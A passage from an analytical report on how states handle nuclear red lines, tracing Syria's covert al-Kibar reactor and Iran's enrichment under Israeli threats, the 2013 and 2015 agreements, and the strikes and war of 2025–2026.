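| It was part of a weapons program | Low | Fuel and a fuel plant found; no known warhead work |

No one has reported finding a working reprocessing plant, but the IAEA linked one related location to "planned reprocessing activities", as quoted in the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

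*Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons program and suggests that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea. That would explain why Syria had no reprocessing plant, because North Korea had one. American officials considered the same idea in 2008 and rejected it because they thought North Korea was working for cash and the reactor was for Syria's own use. The plans for reprocessing in Syria also count against Kelley's theory. Grossi called the reactor very efficient at making material for weapons but cautioned that "intentions cannot be judged". The IAEA's board closed the case on September 9.

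### Hiding instead of stopping

Syria tried to cross the threshold that would provoke an attack before Israel noticed, rather than staying below it. Israel had already bombed an Iraqi reactor that was declared and under inspection, so Syria had little reason to think that openness would protect its own. Syria may also have wanted secrecy because the United States had blocked its open purchases and would surely have tried to block this project too.

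A state that fears attack can keep its nuclear program below the level that would provoke one, or it can hide the program. These strategies conflict, because a state that stops below that level needs the enforcer to see that it has stopped. A hidden program also looks worse than a declared one if the enforcer finds it. American officials treated Syria's efforts to disguise the reactor and clean up the site as evidence against a peaceful purpose.

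Syria could disguise a reactor's shape and cooling system, but it still needed a large building, foreign specialists and shipments from North Korea. Centrifuges are easier to hide than reactors, as Iraq's covert program after 1981 showed.

Concealment also depends on how good the enforcer's intelligence is. In the earlier model, a state with a prize of 10 for finishing a bomb should accept at most a 36 percent chance of a strike that would wipe out its gains. If discovery always leads to such a strike, a six-year project like al-Kibar is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 7 percent a year, or about 4 percent a year for a ten-year project. Syria would have needed more than six years, because it still had to run the reactor and extract the plutonium. Poor intelligence also gives a state a second reason to hide, because in the model it reduces the reward for stopping below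 the trigger.

The choice also depends on what the state wants from its program. In Fuhrmann's account, latent deterrence requires other states to know that a country can make fissile material, and Volpe's bargaining strategy requires a threat that the other side can see, so a secret reactor serves neither purpose. Al-Kibar gave Syria no leverage over Israel or the United States while it was being built, and Syria had no bomb to deter an attack when Israel found it. States that want concessions or protection from latency must therefore reveal some of their capability and take care not to provoke an attack. A government that wants only the finished weapon has more to gain from hiding its program.

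A government can also admit inspectors to its declared sites while working on a bomb elsewhere, as Iraq did after 1981.

### Why Syria apparently did not rebuild

Iraq greatly expanded its nuclear program after Israel bombed Osirak, but Syria seems to have done nothing similar after the strike on al-Kibar. Axios reports that several research and storage sites survived the strike but were mostly inactive.

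Syria had already gone more than three years without any known attempt to replace the reactor when its civil war began in 2011, so the war cannot explain those years. The war probably ruled out a new reactor afterward, because the government was fighting for survival and the Islamic State took control of the area around al-Kibar.

The strike itself probably mattered more in those early years. It destroyed about six years of work, and Syria's leaders soon learned that someone had obtained photographs from inside the building. They would have had to assume that Israel might find a second reactor. In August 2008, snipers killed General Mohammed Suleiman, believed to be one of the few senior officials who knew about the project. Makovsky attributes the killing to the Mossad and Israeli naval commandos, but Israel has never acknowledged it.

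Syria also depended on foreign help more than Iraq did. Only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. Iraq could put thousands of its own scientists to work after 1981, whereas Syria told the IAEA that it lacked the people for a nuclear facility. Syria had an obvious reason to say so, but its reliance on North Korea makes the claim believable. North Korea may never have withdrawn its help. A North Korean delegation visited Syria soon after the strike, and the two countries were still cooperating on missiles in 2008.

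So Syria probably gave up at first because it could not easily replace the reactor it had lost and no longer trusted its ability to keep one secret. Government records or interviews with the Syrian engineers could show whether Assad ordered a replacement and whether North Korea refused to supply one.

Assad's government kept the fuel rods. It may have hoped to use them one day, or feared that moving them would attract attention. The rods were no use for a bomb without a reactor and a reprocessing plant. But they survived for 19 years after the strike, and inspectors did not know about them for most of that time. A new government inherited them without knowing it.

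## Iran and the 250-kilogram line, 2012 to 2018

Unlike Syria, which hid its nuclear material from inspectors, Iran enriched uranium under inspection. Every three months the IAEA reported how much Iran had, to within a kilogram or less. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent. By January 2014 Iran had produced almost twice the 250 kilograms that analysts associated with the line. But it had converted more than half of this to a solid, so its stock of the gas that centrifuges can enrich further was just below the line.

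### The number behind the drawing

In his 2012 speech to the United Nations, Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb and described three stages of enrichment: low, medium and high. He said that Iran had finished the first stage and would finish the second "by next spring, at most by next summer", according to Washington Examiner's *Full Text of Netanyahu’s U.N. Address* (2012). He put the red line before the end of the second stage, when Iran would have enough 20 percent uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment. He gave no figure in kilograms, but analysts translated the line into 240 or 250 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. When an Israeli television interviewer asked him about 240 kilograms, he did not contest the figure, according to The Algemeiner's *Netanyahu Provides More Insight into His Red Line for Iran*.

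Netanyahu based the line on enrichment because Israel could watch it and bomb it. Iran could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, he said, but enrichment plants were large and visible. He added that his information came from public IAEA reports, so Iran and Israel could track the same figures. BICOM, a British research group that focuses on Israel, noted that the line let Iran avoid an attack by stopping production of 20 percent uranium, shipping it abroad or turning it into reactor fuel.

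The amount of enriched uranium gas needed for a bomb depends on how thoroughly a state extracts the uranium-235. The gas is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so 240 kilograms of it contain about 162 kilograms of uranium. With very little waste, Iran could make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from about 174 kilograms of gas. A higher figure makes sense if a government in a hurry would leave more uranium-235 behind. BICOM used 225 kilograms. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs thought that about 200 might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. *Iran's Nuclear Advance* (Hibbs 2013) also noted that nobody had publicly confirmed a specific red line. Iran knew its own stock precisely but could therefore place the line only within a range of about 50 kilograms.

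The United States declined to set a similar limit. Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, concluded from officials' statements that the Obama administration's line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, and that the administration would probably treat enrichment to 90 percent as a sign that Iran was building one. The UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran openly disobeyed. Of the three limits, only Israel's was close to the level at which Iran's stock would level off.

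### Iran's stock of 20 percent uranium

The table gives kilograms of gas. The first figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2012). The other rows are either taken directly from the agency's later quarterly reports of the same title or calculated from them by subtraction.

| Date | Produced since 2010 | Sent for conversion to oxide | Left as gas |
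|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189.4 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| November 2012 | 232.8 | 96.3 | 134.9 |
| February 2013 | 280 | About 111 | 167 |
| May 2013 | 324 | About 141 | 182 |
| August 2013 | 372.5 | 185.1 | 185.8 |
| November 2013 | 410.4 | 213.5 | 196 |
| January 20, 2014 | 447.8 | About 237 | 209.1 |

The IAEA changed how it counted the gas during this period. Its November 2012 report treated gas in cylinders attached to the conversion plant as already converted, but its May 2013 report counted such gas as unconverted. By the later method, Iran would have had about 117 kilograms in August 2012 and up to 149 in November. The slowdown that winter was therefore sharper than it appears in the table.

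Some writers have confused the total amount Iran had produced with the amount it still had in stock. Cirincione, in *Don't Look Now, But the Iran Deal Is Working*, wrote that Iran had roughly 190 kilograms when Netanyahu spoke. Iran had produced that much, but less than half of it was still stored as gas. Making the same mistake with figures from a year later would put Iran's stock more than 100 kilograms over the line.

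Iran kept producing about 15 kilograms a month throughout, but its stock grew by only 15 kilograms between February and May 2013 and by less than 4 between May and August, when it converted about nine-tenths of what it produced. If Iran had converted nothing after November 2012, its stock would have passed 240 kilograms in May or June 2013, when Netanyahu had predicted, and reached about 350 by January 2014.

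The stock was also still below 200 kilograms, the lowest estimate of the line, when the IAEA reported on it in November 2013. Iran signed an interim deal ten days later, and the stock had passed 200 kilograms by January. A cautious government unsure of the limit would behave this way, though the timing could be a coincidence.

### Why the stock stopped growing

The obvious explanation is that Iran feared an attack. Hibbs reported that some Western officials believed this, even though Iran routinely dismissed Israel's threats as bluffs. The Iran Times, a newspaper for Iranians abroad, came to the same conclusion in September 2013.

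But Iran began converting the gas in December 2011, nine months before Netanyahu's speech. According to *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* (Collina and Kimball, 2012), it converted so much between May and August 2012 that its stock barely changed. After the speech, Iran appears to have paused conversion for weeks while the stock kept growing.

Iran also had some reason to doubt Israel's resolve. Israeli officials had urged Washington to consider destroying the underground plant at Fordow if it started enriching to 20 percent. The plant started doing so in December 2011, and nobody attacked it.

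Fear of an attack therefore doesn't explain well why Iran began the conversions, unless it was reacting to earlier threats. It better explains what happened in 2013. In the fall of 2012 Iran's stock was still some 90 kilograms below the 250-kilogram line, so Iran could safely pause conversion. As the stock approached the line, Iran converted a larger share of its production.

Iran said that it was making fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, which runs on uranium enriched to 20 percent. This was partly true. Sanctions prevented Iran from importing the fuel, and its engineers did make fuel assemblies that the reactor used. But the reactor needed much less uranium than Iran was converting. According to the IAEA's August 2013 report, only five of the 33 assemblies in the reactor's core were Iranian-made. By February 2014 Iran had fed 177 kilograms of uranium into the conversion plant, but the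 assemblies it had made contained only about 33 kilograms. Iran also planned more research reactors, but the IAEA described the choice of a site for one of them as still preliminary in its February 2014 report.

Iranian officials sometimes called the conversions a way to build confidence. The 20 percent uranium had been the main focus of American demands since 2009, according to Inter Press Service, so limiting the stock could have helped prepare for talks. Iran could have stopped producing the uranium if reassurance had been its main aim, but by continuing it kept something to trade. A wish to bargain is compatible with fear of an attack, because a government that expects to negotiate also wants to avoid being bombed first. The stock figures alone can't separate the two motives.

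Hassan Rouhani, who promised better relations with the West, won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 and took office in August. The slowdown was already under way, so his election cannot explain it. Iran kept producing 20 percent uranium at the same rate after he took office, and the stock grew slightly faster than it had that summer. But Iran almost stopped installing centrifuges under Rouhani, as the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* observed.

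The stock probably leveled off in 2013 mainly because Iran feared an attack, and secondarily because talks were coming. The fuel program made it easier to comply, because it gave every conversion a civilian explanation and so let Iran stay below Israel's line without admitting it. Records of what Iran's leaders said when the conversions resumed would be much stronger evidence than the timing.

### What Iran could still do

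Converting the uranium to oxide was reversible. Hibbs thought Iran could turn all the oxide back into gas within a few weeks. Albright and Izewicz (2014), in *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock*, estimated that this would take months and warned that the oxide was enough for one bomb if Iran converted it back and enriched it further. They wanted Iran to dilute the material or ship most of it abroad.

Iran had no equipment at the plant to reverse the conversions, and inspectors would probably have noticed if it had installed some. So the conversions gave Israel more warning of a dash for a bomb, though perhaps only a few weeks more. Iran could also have tried to build a bomb without using the oxide.

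Meanwhile, Iran added centrifuges. Its main plant at Natanz had about 9,400 of the basic IR-1 model in August 2012 and 15,416 a year later. Over the same period, the number of more powerful IR-2m centrifuges there rose from zero to 1,008. Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 5 percent or less also grew, and by November 2013 it was more than 7,100 kilograms, enough for several bombs if enriched further.

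Netanyahu's line covered none of this, which is why Lebovic called it incomplete. Each new centrifuge made the limit on uranium enriched to 20 percent less useful.

Iran may have shifted its effort to centrifuges because the line did not restrict them, but it had been expanding Natanz for years and might have continued anyway. It left many of the new machines idle. It was feeding uranium into 54 groups of IR-1s at Natanz in both August 2012 and August 2013. The idle machines added to Iran's latency, and Hibbs saw such equipment as a bargaining chip.

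### The interim deal of 2013

On November 24, 2013, Iran agreed to the Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. From January 20, 2014, it stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and installing more centrifuges. It also promised to dilute half of its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent and convert the rest to oxide. By July it had diluted 108.4 kilograms and fed 100 kilograms into the conversion plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014).

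In return, Iran received some sanctions relief, including access to oil revenue frozen abroad. The other governments released some of the money only as Iran diluted its uranium. Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily and, for the first time, see the workshops where Iran assembled centrifuges.

Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, pointed out that the deal was better, by Netanyahu's own measure, than what his red line had demanded. Netanyahu nevertheless called it a "historic mistake". His speech had presented the red line as a way to gain time until sanctions and diplomacy made Iran dismantle its program, but the deal left Iran with thousands of working centrifuges. A state that respects a red line may avoid an attack for the time being without satisfying the government that drew it.

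The deal also set a ceiling of about 7,650 kilograms on gas enriched to 5 percent or less, but the ceiling applied only at the end of each period. IAEA (2014) put the stock at 8,290 kilograms in November 2014. By the end of June 2015 it had fallen to 7,537 kilograms, according to a Reuters report in the Financial Tribune. That was 1.5 percent below the ceiling, whereas the stock of 20 percent gas had peaked 13 percent below 240 kilograms. Iran could safely get closer to the agreed ceiling because it knew exactly where the ceiling was and when it applied.

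The agreement was also ambiguous about centrifuge research. It let Iran continue existing research but barred it from feeding uranium into new machines at Natanz. In November 2014 inspectors reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into one new centrifuge, an IR-5. Iran said this was permitted, while American officials called the rule ambiguous. Iran agreed to stop, and the Arms Control Association took this as a sign that both sides wanted to keep the deal working.

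### The 2015 nuclear agreement

The same governments reached a longer agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. The UN Security Council endorsed it that month and asked the IAEA to verify it (IAEA 2020). The agreement's limits took effect in January 2016.

| | Iran in late 2013 | Limit under the 2015 agreement | Duration of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
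| Enriched uranium gas | About 7,350 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,000 | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Heavy water | No limit | 130 metric tons, later 90 | 15 years |

The negotiators chose the uranium limits to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. American officials had put it at two to three months before the agreement. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,050 units of separative work. An IR-1 centrifuge does a little less than one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need slightly more than a year. The permitted stock of enriched uranium would save a couple of months, but Iran would lose some time rearranging its centrifuges.

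This target covers more than Netanyahu's limit on one kind of uranium. The more enriched uranium Iran could keep, the fewer centrifuges it would need to break out in the same time. A limit on only the uranium or only the centrifuges would let Iran shorten that time by adding more of the other.

Some critics thought even a year was too short. According to Cirincione, Senator Robert Menendez criticized Secretary of State John Kerry in 2014 for seeking a breakout time of only six to twelve months. Others objected that the main limits would expire and that Iran would keep its skills and store many of its centrifuges.

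Iran stayed closer to some limits than to others. It ran 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, exactly the number allowed, and IAEA (2020) still counted 5,060 in use in November 2020, long after Iran had started to exceed other limits. Its stock of enriched uranium stayed well below the ceiling, at about 60 percent of it in May 2018.

Iran twice exceeded the agreement's limit of 130 metric tons of heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. It had 130.9 tons in February 2016 and 130.1 that November, and both times it sent the excess abroad. Critics saw the overruns as a test of how strictly the other governments would enforce the agreement. The overruns may also have happened because production continued while Iran looked for buyers. Heavy water was of little use for a bomb without a suitable reactor, and Iran had removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak.

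These differences fit the earlier model, in which a state stops further from a limit if crossing it would have serious consequences. Iran could correct an excess of heavy water by shipping some out, and the United States bought 32 tons in 2016. An excess of enriched uranium would have caused more alarm and might have brought back sanctions. The number of centrifuges was easier to control than either, because it changed only when Iran installed or removed machines.

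The agreement also allowed some research on advanced centrifuges. Iran could test small numbers of them with uranium but could not use them to accumulate enriched uranium during the first ten years. Better centrifuges would shorten its breakout time once the limits expired or Iran abandoned them. So Iran could gain experience without exceeding any limit, and nobody could take away that knowledge as they could uranium or equipment.

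### A threatened line and an agreed one

Israel could set its line alone and quickly, and the threat required little of it as long as Iran stayed below the line. But Israel offered Iran nothing for stopping except the hope of avoiding an attack. Iran chose how to comply, and it picked a method it could reverse. The two sides had no agreed procedure for handling small violations, so even a trivial one could have forced Netanyahu to attack or weaken his own threat.

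The agreements took years to negotiate, and the other governments had to grant sanctions relief in return. But the agreements could limit several parts of the program at once, and Iran accepted far closer inspection. Disputes went to a joint commission, so a test of one centrifuge or an extra ton of heavy water did not have to cause a crisis. Iran also gave up far more than it had under Israel's threat, when it kept its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent below about 210 kilograms. Under the interim deal, it eliminated almost all of that stock.

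Sanctions had hurt Iran's economy, and an attack remained possible during the talks. Each may have made Iran more willing to accept limits, so Iran's case does not prove that agreements work better without threats.

Israeli officials later became wary of announcing a precise line. In 2023 one told Axios that Israel did not want to name 90 percent enrichment as its line because Iran might then accumulate uranium enriched to just below that level.

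### The American withdrawal in 2018

An agreed limit also depends on the enforcer keeping its own commitments. Donald Trump, who became president in January 2017, had called the agreement a terrible deal. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region.

On April 30, 2018, Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. They described Iran's work on nuclear weapons before 2004, much of which the IAEA already knew about. Netanyahu argued that Iran had kept the records so that it could resume the work. The documents were evidence about Iran's intentions but did not show that it had exceeded the agreement's limits on uranium or centrifuges.

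Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on May 8 and ordered officials to restore the sanctions. The next day the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, though it was losing much of the trade and oil revenue it had gained by accepting them.

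## Iran at 60% enrichment and the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Iran began to break the limits of the 2015 agreement in the summer of 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Over the next four years it stockpiled no uranium enriched above that level, stayed in the NPT, and announced no decision to build a bomb. Israel and the United States still bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. In February 2026 they began a larger war, in which they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

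### From 3.67 percent to 60

In May 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, Iran stopped observing the agreement's limit on enriched uranium and gave the other members 60 days to make up for its lost trade. In July its stock passed the 300-kilogram limit, and Iran began enriching to 4.5 percent instead of 3.67. It restarted enrichment at Fordow in November and dropped the limit on centrifuges in January 2020. Iran announced these steps publicly and said it would reverse them if it got the promised sanctions relief, so at this stage it was mainly bargaining.

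The larger increases followed attacks that Iran blamed on Israel. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, which Iran began in January 2021. An explosion cut the power at Natanz that April, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 percent. Iran also restricted IAEA inspectors, who could still weigh the enriched uranium at declared plants but no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

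Fear of an attack explains why Iran stopped at 60 percent better than civil demand does, because uranium at that level has almost no civilian use. Nearly all the enrichment work was already done, so going to 90 percent would have saved Iran little time if it later decided to build a bomb. But other governments would probably have taken that step as a decision to build one. Stopping at 60 percent also let Iran threaten to go to 90.

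In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow found very small amounts of uranium particles enriched to nearly 84 percent. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, by the former American intelligence analyst Eric Brewer, links the particles to the way Iran had connected its advanced IR-6 centrifuges, which made it easier to reach weapons grade.

That summer Iran and the United States reached an informal understanding. Iran slowed its accumulation of 60 percent uranium, and the armed groups it supported stopped attacking American forces in the region. The United States paused sanctions on Iranian oil exports. In November 2023, just after the IAEA's board met without censuring Iran, Iran returned to the faster rate and the earlier centrifuge arrangement.

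The table shows the IAEA's estimates of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The weights are for the uranium alone, not the uranium hexafluoride gas that contains it. If little were wasted in further enrichment, about 39 kilograms would yield enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

| Date | Kilograms at 60% | Bombs' worth after further enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 128.3 | 3.3 |
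| February 2024 | 121.5 | 3.1 |
| October 2024 | 182.3 | 4.7 |
| February 2025 | 274.8 | 7.1 |
| May 2025 | 408.6 | 10.5 |
| June 13, 2025 | 440.9 | 11.4 |

In 2012 Netanyahu drew a red line just short of enough enriched uranium for one bomb. By October 2023 Iran had more than three times that amount, at a higher level of enrichment, and nobody had bombed its plants. Either Israel had changed the level at which it would attack, or the 2012 line had never been that level.

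### An asset until the spring of 2024

Brewer's study covers Iran's leaders from the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, to January 2025. It relies on public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials, so its account of the leaders' thinking is largely inferred from Iran's actions.

Iran then had three means of deterring an attack: the armed groups it supported, its missiles and drones, and its ability to build a bomb. Brewer argues that for about six months its leaders believed all three were working. Militias allied with Iran attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria 19 times before the United States first struck back in late October 2023, and more than 170 times by February 4, 2024. The United States declined to seek a censure of Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, and talked its European allies out of seeking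 one. Western diplomats said the United States feared that Iran would respond to a censure by expanding its nuclear program.

Iranian officials seem to have seen this restraint as a success. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, was asked on television whether it was time to build a bomb. He replied that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. A month later his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and implied that Iran had made all the parts.

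But the United States had other reasons to hold back. It wanted to keep the Gaza war from spreading, and it needed time to move forces into the region. Latency may have added to its caution, but we can't tell how much.

On January 28 a militia killed three American soldiers, which was more than the United States would tolerate. American forces struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Iran had the militias stop. Western officials had also told Iran privately that its growing stock of 60 percent uranium was a serious concern. Between January and March Iran diluted a little of that uranium, the first time it had reduced the stock. This is the clearest sign in these years that Iran adjusted its program in response to a warning. But the cut was too small to lengthen Iran's breakout time, and Iran may have made it partly to avoid a censure in March.

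### Threats to build a bomb

On April 1, 2024, Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus and killed seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. Iran retaliated on April 13 by firing more than 300 missiles and drones in its first direct attack on Israel. It then closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, apparently because it expected Israel to hit them.

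While Iran waited for Israel's response, the officer in charge of protecting the nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran reconsider its nuclear doctrine. The official doctrine rested on Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. In May an adviser to Khamenei, Kamal Kharrazi, said that Iran would have to change its doctrine if its existence were at stake. Iranian officials had often threatened to expand the program, but according to Brewer they had not previously threatened to build a weapon. Fuhrmann calls such threats deterrence by proliferation.

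Israel responded on April 19 with a small strike that destroyed air-defense equipment guarding a nuclear site but did not hit the site itself. Iranian leaders may have concluded that the threats had worked. But Washington was also urging Israel to show restraint, and the strike showed that Israel could reach the program's defenses.

### A liability by the end of 2024

Iran lost most of its other protection over the next eight months. Israel killed the leadership of Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran had counted on to retaliate for an attack on its nuclear sites, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on October 1 and did little damage. On October 26 Israel destroyed Iran's best air-defense systems and 12 of the machines it used to mix missile fuel. Assad's government, Iran's only allied state in the region,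 fell in December.

Iranian officials threatened to build a bomb less often as the danger of an attack grew. In October, while Iran again waited for an Israeli response, its nuclear chief stressed how long it would take to leave the NPT, since parliament would have to act and a 90-day notice period would follow. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders now thought threatening to build a bomb invited an attack. The election of a more moderate president, Masoud Pezeshkian, in July may also explain some of the change in tone.

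Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists quietly doing research that could help them build a nuclear weapon. It included computer modeling, metallurgy and work with conventional explosives of the kind such a weapon uses. American officials did not consider this a decision to build one, but by July they had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore a crude device that it could finish sooner.

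Brewer presents this research as a response to Iran's growing weakness. That fits the work on a crude device, but the earlier research had begun by March 2024, when, by his account, Tehran was still confident and Hezbollah was intact. Some of that earlier work may have been hedging that Iran would have done anyway.

### The strikes of June 2025

The United States and Iran had been holding talks since April 2025. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel attacked Iran that morning.

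Israeli aircraft hit nuclear sites, missile forces, air defenses, senior commanders and scientists whom Israel accused of weapons work. On June 22 American bombers struck the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz, and American forces also hit the tunnels at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun turning it into weapons. He was vaguer about how soon Iran could have a bomb: "It could be a year. It could be within a few months." Israel also feared that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles. American and Israeli intelligence agencies believed that Khamenei had not yet approved a bomb.

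The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived. Much of it lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, an August 2026 study by Raz Zimmt for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, reports that Iran also kept at least several hundred advanced centrifuges and many of its experts. In the following months, Iran worked to restore enrichment at Fordow, which the bombs had not completely destroyed, and sped up construction at another underground site, known as Pickaxe Mountain.

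### Why staying below 90 percent did not protect Iran

Israel may have attacked because of Iran's work on the weapon itself, which a limit on enrichment does not cover. Brewer calls this work a key factor in the decision to attack. A government that stops at 60 percent can still alarm other states by studying how to build a device. Outsiders also find such research harder to judge than enrichment is to measure, so Iran could not know how much of it Israel would tolerate.

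But Israel had known about the research for more than a year before it attacked the program. In October 2024 it bombed a building linked to past explosives tests but did not strike the enrichment plants, so something else must have changed by June 2025.

Israel had become less willing to tolerate threats after October 7, but that change also came too early to explain the delay. Brewer gives more weight to American policy. In October 2024 the Biden administration urged Israel not to strike nuclear sites, and Israel, which depended on American military aid, did not attack them. Donald Trump, back in office since January 2025, let the attack go ahead and then joined it.

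By then an attack was also much less dangerous for Israel. Hezbollah could no longer bombard Israeli cities on the same scale, and Iran had lost its best air defenses. After the attack began, Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for it in November 2024, soon after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader. That was before most of the growth in Iran's stock in 2025. The timing suggests that Iran's weakness was an important reason for the attack, though a government can prepare an attack it never carries out.

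The earlier example of an enforcer acting on suspicion shows how these causes could work together. In that example, reducing the harm a strike does to the enforcer lowered the suspicion needed to justify a strike from 33 percent to 10 percent. An enforcer that puts the chance of a bomb at 20 percent would hold back before that reduction and attack after it, even though the target had done nothing new. In Iran's case, suspicion rose while the harm an enforcer could expect from striking fell.

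American consent and Iranian weakness probably best explain when Israel attacked, but the weapons research and the growing stock of uranium better explain why it wanted to attack at all. Israeli cabinet records could help separate these explanations by showing whether ministers committed themselves to an attack before or after they learned about the crude device.

Iran's leaders had misjudged their enforcers. According to INSS, they had long believed that Israel wanted to attack but could not do enough damage, and that the United States could do enough damage but did not want another war. Each belief was reasonable on its own, but Iran could no longer rely on them once Israel could start a war that the United States was willing to join.

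The threat of attack still seems to have kept Iran from building a bomb. INSS thinks Khamenei did not order one because he feared a war with Israel or, worse, with the United States. Iran could have enriched its stock to 90 percent in less than two weeks, but he preferred to advance slowly. He stayed below the most obvious line but misjudged how much Israel would tolerate short of it.

### The war of 2026

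Iran's nuclear program was far weaker in February 2026 than it had been before the June 2025 strikes, but the second attack was much larger. On February 28 Israel and the United States struck targets across the country and killed Khamenei and other senior officials. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier.

Brewer describes the aims as toppling the government and destroying Iran's conventional forces. He attributes the timing to Iran's weakness, the mass protests of early 2026 and fears that Iran was rebuilding its military. American officials' reasons included Iran's missiles, navy and support for armed groups, as well as preventing a bomb. On April 2 Trump said he did not care about the enriched uranium because it was so far underground.

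It is therefore hard to name a nuclear limit that would have kept Iran safe in 2026. Giving up the remaining uranium might have removed one reason for the war, but not the others.

Iran fought back harder than it had in 2025. It attacked American bases and energy sites in the Gulf and shut the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The resulting fuel shortage raised prices worldwide. Brewer concludes that Iran held back in 2024 and 2025 because it thought its enemies' aims were limited, and that it stopped holding back when its government's survival was at stake.

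The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on April 8. In June they signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to reach an agreement on the nuclear program and sanctions. Fighting resumed in July after attacks on ships in the strait. On July 14 American forces struck Iran for the fourth day in a row and reimposed a naval blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US launches new Iran strikes, reimposes naval blockade* (2026). The deadline for a nuclear agreement passed on August 17 without one.

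### How things stood in late 2026

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described a confidential IAEA report dated November 13. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was, what condition it was in or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats had said they believed the plant was inside the tunnel complex at Isfahan.

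The agency could not verify the 60 percent uranium either. Its head, Rafael Grossi, had said in March that a significant amount was probably in the same tunnels. In its November report, the agency noted regular vehicle traffic around the entrance and asked for access to count the material. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran is moving some of the uranium toward the enrichment plant. The vehicles might also be there for repairs or other work, and inspectors could find out if Iran let them in.

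Iran would need only a small plant to enrich this stock to weapons grade. Turning 60 percent uranium into 25 kilograms at 93 percent takes about 130 separative work units. Five hundred of Iran's basic centrifuges could do that in three or four months, and advanced ones could do it faster. Iran could also try to build a crude bomb from the 60 percent uranium without enriching it further. Nobody has shown that Iran is enriching the stock to weapons grade or building a crude bomb from it.

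Like the strike on Osirak, these strikes reduced Iran's capability and made what was left harder to measure. In June 2025 the IAEA could estimate the stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Seventeen months later it called its lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern". Iran blames the attacks for the dispute. It has an obvious reason not to tell the governments that bombed it where the uranium is, but its secrecy gives them less reason to believe it has stopped.

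Talks had not resumed in earnest. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reported on November 9 that Trump was giving his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting. Three days later, Trump said the United States did not need a deal and reassigned Vice President JD Vance, who had been working on one and had blamed the war for the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections. The Arms Control Association thought Trump was also unlikely to escalate, because Republicans and Democrats would probably both object.

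Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that Iran had never left the negotiating table but did not trust the United States. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that he wanted Washington either to accept seven Iranian demands or to take steps to build confidence first. He added that Iran was better prepared for another war than it had been for the last one.

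### Did hedging fail?

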